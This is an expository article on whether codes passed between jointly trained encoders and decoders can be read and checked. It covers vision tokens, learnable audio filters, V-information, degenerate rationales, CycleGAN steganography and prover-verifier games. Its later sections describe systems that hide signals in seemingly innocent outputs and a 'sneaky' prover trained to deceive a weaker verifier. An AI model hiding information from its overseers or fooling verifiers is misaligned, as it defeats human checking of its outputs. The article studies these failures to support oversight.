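# Interpretability and Checkability of Encoders Trained Jointly with Their Decoders

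## Encoders, decoders, and what it means to read or check a code

An encoder is the learned part of a system that turns raw input, such as an image, a sound recording or a long document, into a code. The code may consist of single numbers, vectors (ordered lists of numbers) or symbols. A second model, the decoder, uses the code to answer a question, pick an action, or classify or rebuild the original input. Developers often train the two parts jointly, adjusting both to lower one shared loss, a number that grows as the system's outputs get worse. Joint training favours codes that lead to good outputs, but the loss has no term for whether a person or another model could interpret them.

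People may want to examine a code to find out whether a driving system detected a pedestrian, or whether an assistant read the small print in a photographed contract. A reader is anyone or anything, other than the trained decoder, that tries to interpret a code. It can be a person, a monitoring model, or a probe, which is a small predictor that researchers fit afterwards to test whether they can recover some property from the code. A claim about a code is checkable if a reader can test it and would probably notice if it were false.

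### From a photograph to vision tokens

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and replies in text. For example, someone might show it a photograph of a street crossing and ask what colour the traffic light is. The language model that writes the reply works on sequences of vectors, ordinarily one for each token (a word or a piece of one), so the photograph has to be turned into a sequence of vectors too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to these systems, describes a common way to do this. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches, gives each patch a vector, and refines the vectors through self-attention, in which every patch's vector draws on all the others. The result is a sequence of vision tokens, each a vector that represents part of the image and takes the place of a word.

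In the open model described in *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tile of 448 × 448 pixels becomes 256 vision tokens. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes the steps of this reduction in the successor model, InternVL3.5. The encoder starts from a grid of 32 × 32 positions, each covering 14 × 14 pixels, and the system then merges every 2 × 2 block into one token, leaving a grid of 16 × 16. A small connecting network also brings each vector to the length that the language model uses for words. That length is 4,096 in Qwen3-VL-8B, another open model, according to *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026). So the patch of street with the traffic light in it arrives as a list of several thousand numbers, none of which has a name. The language model then treats this list as it would treat a word. In the related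 Qwen 2.5 VL, the patch vectors go into the context like any other token's embedding, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

A bottleneck is a point that all information from encoder to decoder must pass through. In the simplest design, the vision tokens are a bottleneck. Despite the name, a bottleneck need not be narrow. A code of 256 tokens with 4,096 numbers each would hold 1,048,576 numbers, whereas the tile itself has only 602,112 colour values (448 × 448 pixels in three colours). Such a code has plenty of room for things that no reader has thought to look for. In some designs, the input tokens are only part of the bottleneck. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a mechanism called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them directly to the internal states of the language model's first three layers. A reader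 who examined only the input tokens would miss the information added this way.

During training the system sees the photograph, the question and the right answer, "red". Zhu and colleagues write the loss as

L(θ) = − Σ wᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over text tokens only,

where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the system, xᵢ is the token at position i, wᵢ is a weight, and p_θ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token after seeing everything before it. The loss is small when the model gave "red" a high probability. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each adjustable number, by working backward from the loss at the predicted word, through the decoder and the vision tokens, to the encoder's own numbers. It then moves the numbers in both parts a small step in the direction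 that lowers the loss, so that encoder and decoder change to suit each other.

The vision tokens appear in this formula only as context, so they have no correct value and unusual values are not penalized. This arrangement, which *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) also uses, allows a private code, a convention that the jointly trained encoder and decoder rely on and that differs from the code's apparent meaning.

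Systems differ in how much of their training is joint. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues started with a separately trained encoder and language model, then updated every parameter together. The Qwen team first trained only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained everything on about a trillion more. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that the vision and audio encoders stayed frozen during pre-training. At that stage, the language model had to adapt to encoders that could not change. At the other end, Kimi K3's developers trained the vision encoder from scratch together with the language model, according to Brown and colleagues.

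An encoder first trained to match pictures with captions has a known purpose apart from its present decoder. This gives someone reading its code a starting point that an encoder trained from scratch with its decoder lacks. Brown and colleagues trained models of both kinds on the same data with the same total compute. The encoder trained jointly from scratch did as well as the pretrained ones on questions about images, and using 60 per cent of the compute for separate pretraining made results clearly worse. Their language models had at most 6.4 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest systems. If it does, developers have one less reason to keep using pretrained encoders, the more familiar kind.

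They also tested models with no encoder, in which a single linear map feeds raw patches to the language model. These did worse on visual understanding, even after the team enlarged the language model by the encoder's parameter count. Their codes are also hard to read, because encoding happens inside the language model and no clear boundary marks where the code is finished.

### Learned front ends that a person can inspect

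Some encoders are readable by construction, and the clearest cases come from audio. For decades, speech systems began with a mel filterbank, a fixed set of filters that measure a sound's energy in each of several frequency bands, spaced to imitate human hearing. SincNet (2018) and LEAF (2021) replaced the fixed filters with learned ones, but each filter still covers a frequency band.

Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet*, let training choose just two numbers per filter, the frequency f₁ at which the band begins and the frequency f₂ at which it ends. A formula supplies the rest of the filter:

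g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), with sinc(x) = sin(x)/x,

where n counts audio samples. The first term passes everything below f₂ and the second subtracts everything below f₁. An ordinary convolutional layer, by contrast, learns every point of every filter freely. With 80 filters of 100 points each, that makes 8,000 learned numbers against SincNet's 160.

The 160 numbers are frequencies in hertz, so a person can read them directly. After training SincNet to identify speakers, Ravanelli and Bengio added up its filters and found three peaks: one in the range of voice pitch, one near 500 Hz, the average first resonance of English vowels, and one between 900 and 1,400 Hz, which includes some important second resonances. The free filters also concentrated on low frequencies but showed no clear peaks at those resonances, and some had noisy responses or covered several unrelated bands.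 The constraint did not reduce accuracy on the LibriSpeech recordings, where SincNet misidentified 0.96 per cent of speakers and the free version 1.00 per cent.

Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, used Gabor filters, each a wave under a bell-shaped envelope, whose two learned parameters are a centre frequency and a bandwidth. They state joint training in one line:

θ*, ψ* = arg min E[ L(g_θ(F_ψ(x)), y) ]

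Here F_ψ is the front end with parameters ψ, g_θ is the classifier with parameters θ, x is the sound, and y is the correct label. Training chooses ψ and θ together to minimize the average loss. This is the same scheme as in the photograph example, but the designers left a different amount for training to determine. When Zeghidour and colleagues let training alter every point of the filters, which took 200 times as many parameters, the filters started close to a mel filterbank and ended up spiky and scattered across the frequency axis.

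Inspecting a learnable encoder's parameters can show that training barely changed some of them. In *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2024) trained LEAF, a learnable filterbank, on three speech tasks and compared its parameters before and after. The centre frequencies and bandwidths had hardly moved. Only the last stage, a kind of automatic volume control for each band, had changed. On keyword spotting, the fully trained front end scored 95.2 per cent, against 94.8 for one left at its starting values. They used a single fixed learning rate, so a different training setup might move the filters further.

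Anyone can check a claim about such a band, for example that a filter passes 300 to 420 Hz, by feeding in pure tones and measuring the output. A person can read from the frequencies what each channel measures, but not how the later layers use it.

A free stack of layers offers even less to inspect. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a front end of two convolutional layers that start from random values and are trained with the rest of the recogniser, and notes that this blurs the border between feature extraction and acoustic model. An engineer can still plot the frequency response of one free filter in the first layer, but several layers with nonlinear steps between them have no single response curve. A vision encoder is a deep stack of this kind.

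Readable learned filterbanks remain a minority choice. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022), in *EfficientLEAF*, found that neither LEAF nor their own cheaper version consistently beat a fixed mel filterbank across six tasks, and *MelT* (2026) still treats the fixed version as what production systems use. Gemma 4's audio encoder also takes mel filterbank inputs, but it passes them through two convolutional layers and twelve further layers of a larger design, so the bands are readable but the vectors that reach the language model are not. Readable learned filters are still used in small devices. In *SincDPNet*, Chowdhury, Samui and Saha (2026) put a SincNet-style layer at the front of a bathroom-sound classifier meant for monitoring older people without a camera. Its smallest selected version has 25 filters and a total of 2,848 parameters, and it reached 75.7 per cent accuracy in a room absent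 from training. Because the bands are in hertz, Chowdhury and colleagues could trace part of the classifier's confusion between water sounds to overlapping spectra.

### Carrying, labelling and using

Asking whether a code is interpretable combines several questions. For the street photograph, one is whether the vision tokens contain any information about the colour of the traffic light, so that some predictor could tell red from green given only those 256 vectors.

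Labels can also be incomplete. A developer might find a quantity in the code that rises whenever the light is red, and name it "red light". If the quantity also rises for brake lights and sunsets, the name is too narrow. The quantity may even vary slightly with the weather in a way that the decoder can use. Such information, carried by a named part of the code but not described by its name, is called leakage.

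The language model may also fail to use information that the code carries. For example, it might answer "red" because the cars in the picture are standing still, without using the colour information from the encoder. *A failure of Imagination* similarly argues that vision-language models fail to use visual representations for text. A probe that recovers the colour perfectly would not be evidence against this shortcut, because it tests only what the code carries. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the code and see whether the answer changes.

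Which of these matters most depends on who is reading the code, so the same code can be adequate for one reader and useless to another. A developer with access to the weights can fit probes, edit codes and retrain, and mostly wants to find faults. A human overseer who must approve or investigate a decision needs labels that are accurate for that particular decision, and usually has little time and no access to the internals. An automated monitor reads every code as the system runs, but it can use only the predictor it was built with.

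### How much a given reader can extract

Classical information theory is of limited help with this, because Shannon's measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the trouble with intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the cipher. An analyst without the key gets nothing from them. Their alternative, V-information, writes the reader into the definition:

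I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

X is the code and Y is the property the reader wants to know, such as the colour of the light. V, the predictive family, is the set of predictors available to this reader, such as all linear formulas or all networks of a certain size. Each predictor assigns a probability to every possible value of Y, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true value. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half, two bits for one quarter, and zero for a probability of one. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach without the code, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with it. The difference is the number of bits by which the code improves this reader's forecasts.

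Xu and colleagues require that the family V always allow a reader to ignore the code, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference equals Shannon's mutual information.

Two readers can differ greatly in what they recover from the same code. In a small example, the code is two bits, A and B, each the result of a fair coin toss, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

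| A | B | Label | Linear reader's best forecast that the label is 1 | Forecast by a reader with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | close to 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | close to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | close to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | close to 0 |

Without the code, both readers can only treat the label as equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit for each. The linear reader computes a score w₁A + w₂B + c and converts it into a probability. When all three weights are zero, every forecast is one half. Raising w₁ slightly changes the forecast only on the two rows where A is 1. The label is 1 on one of those rows and 0 on the other, so the gain on one cancels the loss on the other to first order. The same holds for w₂, and for c over all four rows. The gradient is therefore zero, and because the loss is convex in the weights, no other weights give a lower loss. H_V(Y|X) is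 therefore also 1 bit, and the linear reader extracts 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A reader with one hidden layer of two units can compute the label. The first unit outputs A + B, and the second outputs A + B − 1, or zero where that would be negative. Subtracting twice the second output from the first gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four rows, which matches the label. Making the final step steeper brings the reader's forecasts arbitrarily close to certainty, so H_V(Y|X) is 0 and the reader extracts the full 1 bit.

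The code is the same in both calculations, so its readability depends on the reader. A claim that a code is readable is incomplete unless it specifies the property and the family of predictors. Examining one component at a time would not have helped either, because even an unlimited reader learns nothing about the label from A alone or B alone.

An encoder could also have added the exclusive-or of A and B to the code as a third number. This would add no Shannon information, because A and B already determine the label, but it would raise the linear reader's score from 0 bits to 1. A decoder with a hidden layer works equally well with either code, so a loss that measures only the decoder's answers does little to favor the one that is easier for outsiders to read.

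In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) applied the measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy, which both people and machines read. They had one language model decide which listings to select and trained another to predict those decisions, with and without the listing text. After ChatGPT's release, the information a machine reader could get from the text about the decisions rose by 0.143 bits, over 40 per cent of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information people could use. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the first concerns an AI agent's choices and the second concerns people's own. Even so, the listings' ordinary English became more informative to machines while staying about as informative to people.

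For simple families of predictors, Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from samples approaches the true value as the number of samples grows. With large neural networks, as Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge, training is not guaranteed to find the best predictor in the family. A measurement of zero bits may mean that the code is empty, that the reader belongs to a family too weak for the code, like the linear reader above, or that the reader was trained badly.

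## How joint training lets an encoder and decoder agree on a private meaning

A jointly trained encoder and decoder can change what their code means without changing the loss, because the loss depends on the decoder's output and not on how the code represents it. Similarly, if two people who write to each other in code agree to swap the symbols for "red" and "green", they understand each other as well as before, but an outsider using the old key misreads both colors.

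### Many codes with the same loss

Let E be the encoder and D the decoder, so that the system's output for an input x is D(E(x)). Let T be any invertible map on codes, which means that a second map, T⁻¹, recovers the original code from the changed one. Now replace the encoder with T∘E, which encodes as before and then applies T. Replace the decoder with D∘T⁻¹, which undoes T and then decodes as before. For every input,

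(D∘T⁻¹)((T∘E)(x)) = D(T⁻¹(T(E(x)))) = D(E(x)).

If an encoder swaps the meanings of its symbols and the decoder changes to match, the outputs stay the same, and so does any loss that depends only on them. Ten symbols can be matched to ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways, all with the same loss. A code made of continuous numbers has infinitely many equivalents.

Some of these equivalent codes are much easier to read than others. In the earlier two-bit example, T could replace B with the exclusive-or of A and B. This map is invertible because A and the exclusive-or together determine B. It makes the label directly available to the linear reader without changing the decoder's answers.

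Real systems have less freedom than this, because the architecture must be able to represent the changed encoder and decoder. SincNet's first layer can reorder its filters, but each filter remains a frequency band. In a vision-language model, the layers that process vision tokens also process word vectors, so they cannot undo an arbitrary change to the vision tokens without disturbing how they handle text. Freezing the encoder, as in Gemma 4's pre-training, fixes its output. Many designs still allow a large family of changes. If the encoder ends by multiplying by a matrix W and the decoder begins by multiplying by a matrix V, then replacing W with MW and V with VM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the product VW and the outputs unchanged.

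The convention also depends on where training starts. Gradient descent moves the parameters in small steps and often ends near where it began, as with LEAF, whose filter frequencies hardly changed. A pretrained encoder can therefore keep much of its old convention. A random start leads to an arbitrary convention. Shuffling the encoder's output channels and the decoder's matching inputs before training would leave every later step the same except for the channel order.

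Regularisation, a penalty added to the loss to keep solutions simple, rules out some of the codes that the encoder and decoder could agree on. A common form penalises the sum of the squared weights. This discourages codes that need large weights, but rotating the code leaves the sum unchanged, and a rotation can mix every quantity in the code with every other. A penalty on the absolute size of the numbers in the code favours codes with many zeros and so excludes most rotations, but it still allows the numbers to be reordered or their signs flipped.

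None of these pressures favours meanings that people would recognise, unless a designer builds the meaning in, as Ravanelli and Bengio did with SincNet. But the argument proves only that equally good private codes exist. Whether training finds them has to be settled by experiment, and some of the clearest experiments use systems whose code looks perfectly readable.

### When the code is a few words of the input

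Researchers developed selective rationalisation to explain the predictions of text classifiers. The encoder takes a whole text, such as a beer review, and selects a few words, called the rationale. The decoder receives only those words and predicts the label, for example whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. Yuan and Yu (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, credit Lei and colleagues with the first framework of this kind, in 2016. Training minimises the decoder's loss plus a penalty for selecting too many words or scattering them too widely, without any examples of which words the encoder should select.

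This approach is appealing because of what *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls certification of exclusion: words that the encoder left out cannot have contributed to the prediction. But this holds only for the text the decoder reads. The encoder reads the full text, and its choice of words can reveal the answer to the decoder.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an example with two classes. The encoder predicts the class from the full text, then selects the first word for one class and the last word for the other. The decoder can then predict the class from the word's position alone. Its accuracy is perfect and the one-word rationale is as short as possible, but the selected word does not explain the classification. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe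 a version in which a comma stands for one class and a full stop for the other. Researchers in this field call such solutions degenerate. The encoder and decoder share a private code, in which words that appear to be evidence serve as class labels.

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 words out of 100, so the positions alone can carry at most log₂(75,287,520) ≈ 26.2 bits, while a two-class label needs only 1 bit. If the five words must be consecutive, there are 96 possible positions, which can carry at most about 6.6 bits. Both figures assume that the decoder can tell where the words were in the text. If it can't, the choice of words can still carry the label, as with the comma and the full stop.

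Trained systems have produced such selections. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reproduces a negative review that compares a beer to swamp water. From this review, one cooperative model selected a full stop followed by "looks", and then the word "no" twice. Its encoder had received a predicted label as an extra input, which was meant to improve accuracy but also made it easier for the encoder to signal the label.

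Yuan and Yu counted how often the prediction was right although the selection was poor. They called a selection poor if it included at most 20 per cent of the words that people had marked as evidence, and if at least 30 per cent of it was punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. With BERT, a pretrained language model, 47.7 per cent of the test reviews had a right prediction and a poor selection. When they required half the selection to be such words, the figure fell to 12.4 per cent. Some of these right predictions will have been luck, so the counts do not measure private codes directly.

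Yuan and Yu found that a stronger network did not improve the encoder's word selections. They scored the selections by F1, which combines the share of human-marked words that the encoder found with the share of its choices that people had marked. In the basic framework, BERT scored 32.0 out of 100, while a much smaller recurrent network scored 41.8. Yuan and Yu attribute this to the way BERT mixes information between words until all the word vectors in a sentence resemble each other, which makes evidence hard to separate from irrelevant words. Their remedy, which splits BERT into an encoder and a decoder and removes irrelevant words along the way, raised F1 by up to 17 per cent over earlier methods that used pretrained language models.

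Poor selections can also come from a training problem called interlocking. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* illustrates it with a text of two sentences, of which the first is more informative. Encoder and decoder share one payoff, the negative of the loss:

| | Decoder fitted to sentence 1 | Decoder fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder selects sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
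| Encoder selects sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best possible payoff is −1. But suppose the encoder starts by selecting sentence 2, and the decoder adapts to that. If the encoder alone then switches to sentence 1, the payoff falls from −2 to −10, because the decoder has never learned to use that sentence, and if the decoder alone switches, the payoff falls to −20. Small steps by either part also lower the payoff, so the pair stays at −2.

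Let π be the probability that the encoder selects sentence 1. For a fixed decoder, the expected loss is π times its loss on sentence 1 plus (1 − π) times its loss on sentence 2, which is a straight line in π. If the decoder always adapts to the encoder, the loss at each π is the lowest value among all these lines. The minimum of a set of straight lines is concave, so it never dips below the straight line joining its endpoints. Its low points are therefore at π = 0 and π = 1, where the encoder always selects the same sentence, and training can get stuck at whichever end has the higher loss.

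Better optimisation can fix interlocking, because an interlocked pair has a higher loss than it could have. The 2021 work adds a second decoder that sees a weighted blend of all the sentences, which gives the encoder some information about the ones it is not selecting. A private code needs a different remedy, because a pair that has one may already have the lowest possible loss, and better optimisation only makes the code more reliable.

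### An evaluator trained apart from the pair

If the selected words or pixels really are the evidence, a competent decoder that has never worked with this encoder should be able to use them too. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, turned this idea into a test. They studied methods that explain a classification by selecting a few features of each input, such as pixels, and that train encoder and decoder jointly to maximise

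E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s) ].

Here s is the selection, m(x, s) is the input with all unselected features masked out, and q is the probability the decoder gives to the correct label y. λR(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features.

One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel per image. One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit, but the encoder had already classified the image and used the pixel's position to pass the answer to the decoder. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixel positions, so the choice of one can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

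Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective favours this outcome. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. The encoder can reserve one position for each class, so any further feature would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. The reparametrisation argument showed only that private codes can be as good as readable ones, but here the penalty for long explanations makes the private code better than an honest selection of several features.

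A subtler failure is that the encoder can leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. Heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death when troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when it is normal. The encoder can use the troponin value to select the matching image and omit troponin from the explanation. The decoder can then infer the troponin result from which image it received. On artificial data with one such deciding feature, three jointly trained methods selected it in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases.

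To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate model, EVAL-X. They randomly hide or keep each pixel of every training image, as if by coin toss, and EVAL-X learns to predict the label from the visible pixels. Because the choice is random, the pattern of visible pixels carries no information about the label, and EVAL-X can learn only from their values. The tester then gives EVAL-X the pixels the encoder selected and measures its accuracy. EVAL-X is an independent evaluator, a second decoder trained without contact with the encoder and decoder under test.

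Two simpler tests do not work as well. A classifier trained only on complete images may respond unpredictably to masked ones. Training a new classifier on the encoder's selections avoids that problem, but the new classifier can learn the private code from them, so the evaluator must never train on the encoder's output.

The same idea gives a way to train an encoder. In REAL-X, also by Jethani and colleagues, the decoder learns only from randomly masked inputs, and the encoder learns to select features that help this decoder. The decoder never adapts to the encoder, so the two cannot develop a convention together. The results on handwritten digits were as follows, with INVASE as another earlier method and BASE-X as a jointly trained control that used REAL-X's optimisation procedure:

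| Method | Accuracy with its own decoder | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X loses nearly all its accuracy when the decoder changes, falling to 11.4 per cent, which is close to guessing among ten digits. BASE-X signalled some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting very few pixels or none.

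A gap between the columns suggests a private code but doesn't measure it. INVASE lost 43 points, but Jethani and colleagues attribute this to poor optimisation, which left it selecting much the same pixels for every digit. The evaluator, EVAL-X, can also contribute to the gap. Because a coin toss decides whether to show each of the 784 pixels, it trains on images with about 392 visible pixels and almost never on images with only one. In theory a perfectly trained EVAL-X would handle any subset, but a real one may score low on very sparse selections because they are unfamiliar. This hardly affects the verdict on L2X, since no classifier could reach 96 per cent accuracy from one pixel without a private code, but it matters more for selections of moderate quality.

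They repeated the comparison on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X fell from 75.0 per cent with its own decoder to 54.0 under EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3 to 51.7, close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays, presented in random order, by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The study was small, with two raters and one diagnosis, but REAL-X did best in both the human rankings and the automatic test.

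In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) still listed encoders that signal the class among the known faults of rationalised classifiers. Their system goes further in separating the two tasks. One network classifies the complete text and also marks the words that support each class. They train the classifier only on complete texts, never on the selections, so it cannot learn a code hidden in them. The markings could still exploit quirks that the classifier already has, because training adjusts them until the classifier responds in the desired way.

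### Details hidden in a visible map

A selected comma looks suspicious. A private code is harder to notice when the visible part of the code is sensible, as Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, discovered. CycleGAN is a method that learns to convert images from one style to another and back without matched pairs of examples. Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. The encoder F turns a photograph into a map, and the decoder G turns the map back into a photograph. One part of the training rewards maps that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. The other part is the cycle loss,

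‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

which is small when a photograph x survives the trip to a map and back, and likewise a map y.

The decoder reconstructed details that were not visible in the encoder's map. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the area as plain grey, yet the decoder reproduced the dots exactly. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found that areas that had looked empty contained a fine texture that a real map lacked.

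Invisible noise added to the maps, with a standard deviation of about 3 out of 256 brightness levels, changed the reconstructed photographs almost as much as stronger noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, even though the visible roads and buildings are also smooth patterns. A faint, high-frequency signal on top of the map therefore carried most of the information about the photograph.

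The encoder hid details in the map because the cycle loss penalises any difference between the original photograph and its reconstruction. Many photographs fit the same map but may differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so the map had to carry these details in a form that still looked realistic. The decoder adapted along with the encoder. Chu and colleagues could make it produce any photograph they chose by adding a faint signal to almost any map, and they needed a weaker signal as training went on.

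A person could compare such a map with the photograph, find every road in the right place, and still not know what the decoder was using. The hidden detail is a form of leakage. The noise test is easy to run and doesn't require knowing what the hidden signal is, but it works only because this signal was fragile. A private code spread over large features, such as a slight shift of every road, would survive both noise and compression.

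### Training against an adversary

A test applied after training can expose a private code but not prevent one. The main alternative is to add an opponent during training, so that a private code raises the loss.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a second decoder that sees only the words the encoder left out. The encoder pays a penalty of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0),

where L_p is the ordinary decoder's loss, L_c is the loss of the decoder that reads the leftovers, and h is a margin. If the encoder signals the class with a comma, the real evidence stays among the leftovers. The second decoder then predicts well, L_c is small, and the penalty is large. To avoid it, the encoder must select the evidence. However, nothing in the penalty makes the ordinary decoder use the evidence, and it could still go by the position of the first selected word.

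Chang and colleagues use an imitator instead. One encoder selects words from texts that belong to a class, while the imitator selects words from texts that do not and tries to pass them off as the first encoder's choices. A comma is useless as a signal because both kinds of text contain commas, so the imitator can select one too. The first encoder does best by choosing words that are more frequent in its class. The proof treats a text as an unordered collection of independent words, so it does not cover codes based on position.

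In both schemes the encoder still cooperates with its decoder. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, gave the encoder itself a motive to mislead. They call it the prover, and the decoder the verifier. The game goes as follows:

1. The verifier, which is too weak to solve the problems alone, fixes its strategy.
2. A problem arrives with a yes-or-no answer.
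3. The prover, which is more powerful, sends a message that argues for "yes", whatever the true answer is.
4. The verifier examines the problem and the message and gives a probability for "yes".
5. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the true answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gave to "yes".

The same result benefits both the prover and the verifier when the true answer is "yes", but the prover gains by deceiving the verifier when it is "no". A message therefore helps the verifier only if the verifier can check it against the problem. A private signal for "yes" would not help, because the prover would send it every time.

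The outcome of the game depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first, and on when the verifier sees the problem. If the prover has to commit first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, since the verifier would use any informative message to recognise the "no" cases. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can choose to always give that problem's answer, and it learns no way of checking. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits first, before the problem is revealed, the stable outcomes are exactly the reliable protocols. When both choose at once, every reliable protocol is stable, but so are some useless outcomes, such as a verifier that ignores all messages. Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation, which corresponds most closely to choosing at once, and then tested what the verifier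 had learned.

One task used images of 10 × 10 red and blue squares, and each image contained a plus sign in one of the two colours. The verifier could process only part of the image, so it depended on the prover for where to look. After training, if the plus had the right colour, the prover sent its position. Otherwise, the prover sent the position of the most similar-looking patch, and the verifier checked that patch and rejected the claim.

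High accuracy in training would not have proved much, because the verifier might have learned to recognise some habit of the prover that gave away the answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and continued to train the prover against it. They also optimised the messages directly to win acceptance. The verifier from the game withstood both attacks almost perfectly. They put a second verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the true answer, through the same attacks. It accepted all the true claims and rejected none of the false ones. (The tables label this score of zero "precision", but the captions also call it specificity, the share of false claims rejected, and only that reading is compatible with accepting every true claim.)

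This matters for ordinary joint training, in which the encoder and decoder always cooperate. A decoder that has never received a misleading code has had no reason to learn to check codes, so its accuracy with its own encoder is little evidence that the code is trustworthy. The tasks were tiny, however, and the guarantee is limited. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that stable outcomes match reliable protocols only under restrictive assumptions, including that the prover never randomises. The paper proposes games with several rounds of questions or more than one prover, which in theory let a weak verifier check much harder problems than it could with a single message.

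### What checkability costs

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, took the game to large language models. At OpenAI they trained models of the GPT-4 family to write out solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Their formal definition of checkability involves a prover π, a verifier v that returns a score between 0 and 1, and a family H of possible provers, for example all models of a certain size and design. The prover is checkable by this verifier if two conditions hold:

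- Completeness: for every problem x, the solution π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Soundness is the stricter condition because it covers every prover in the family, including deceptive ones. It strengthens the requirement that a reader would probably notice a false claim, and like V-information, it depends on the reader. Kirchner and colleagues accept that no neural network will meet these conditions exactly, so they look for high acceptance rates for correct solutions and few successful deceptions in a limited set of attacks.

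Training ran in rounds. At the start of each round, a small verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using samples from all earlier provers. A much larger prover then practised two roles, assigned through its prompt. In the helpful role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The sneaky solutions went into the next verifier's training data. Every round restarted from the same initial models, so only the data changed.

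A comparison prover trained only to give correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than they judged the untrained model's solutions. So even a code made of ordinary words became harder for readers to follow when training didn't reward clarity.

In the game, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool each new verifier than it had needed for the last. Human judges also got better at assessing the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they assessed them as well as they had the original model's solutions, although the prover had become considerably more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues had trained the provers only against the small verifier, so the benefit to people was a side effect. The sneaky prover's errors became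 harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

The method worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

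The helpful prover remained less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 20 percentage points, with 60 per cent accuracy instead of 80. A developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to accept that loss.

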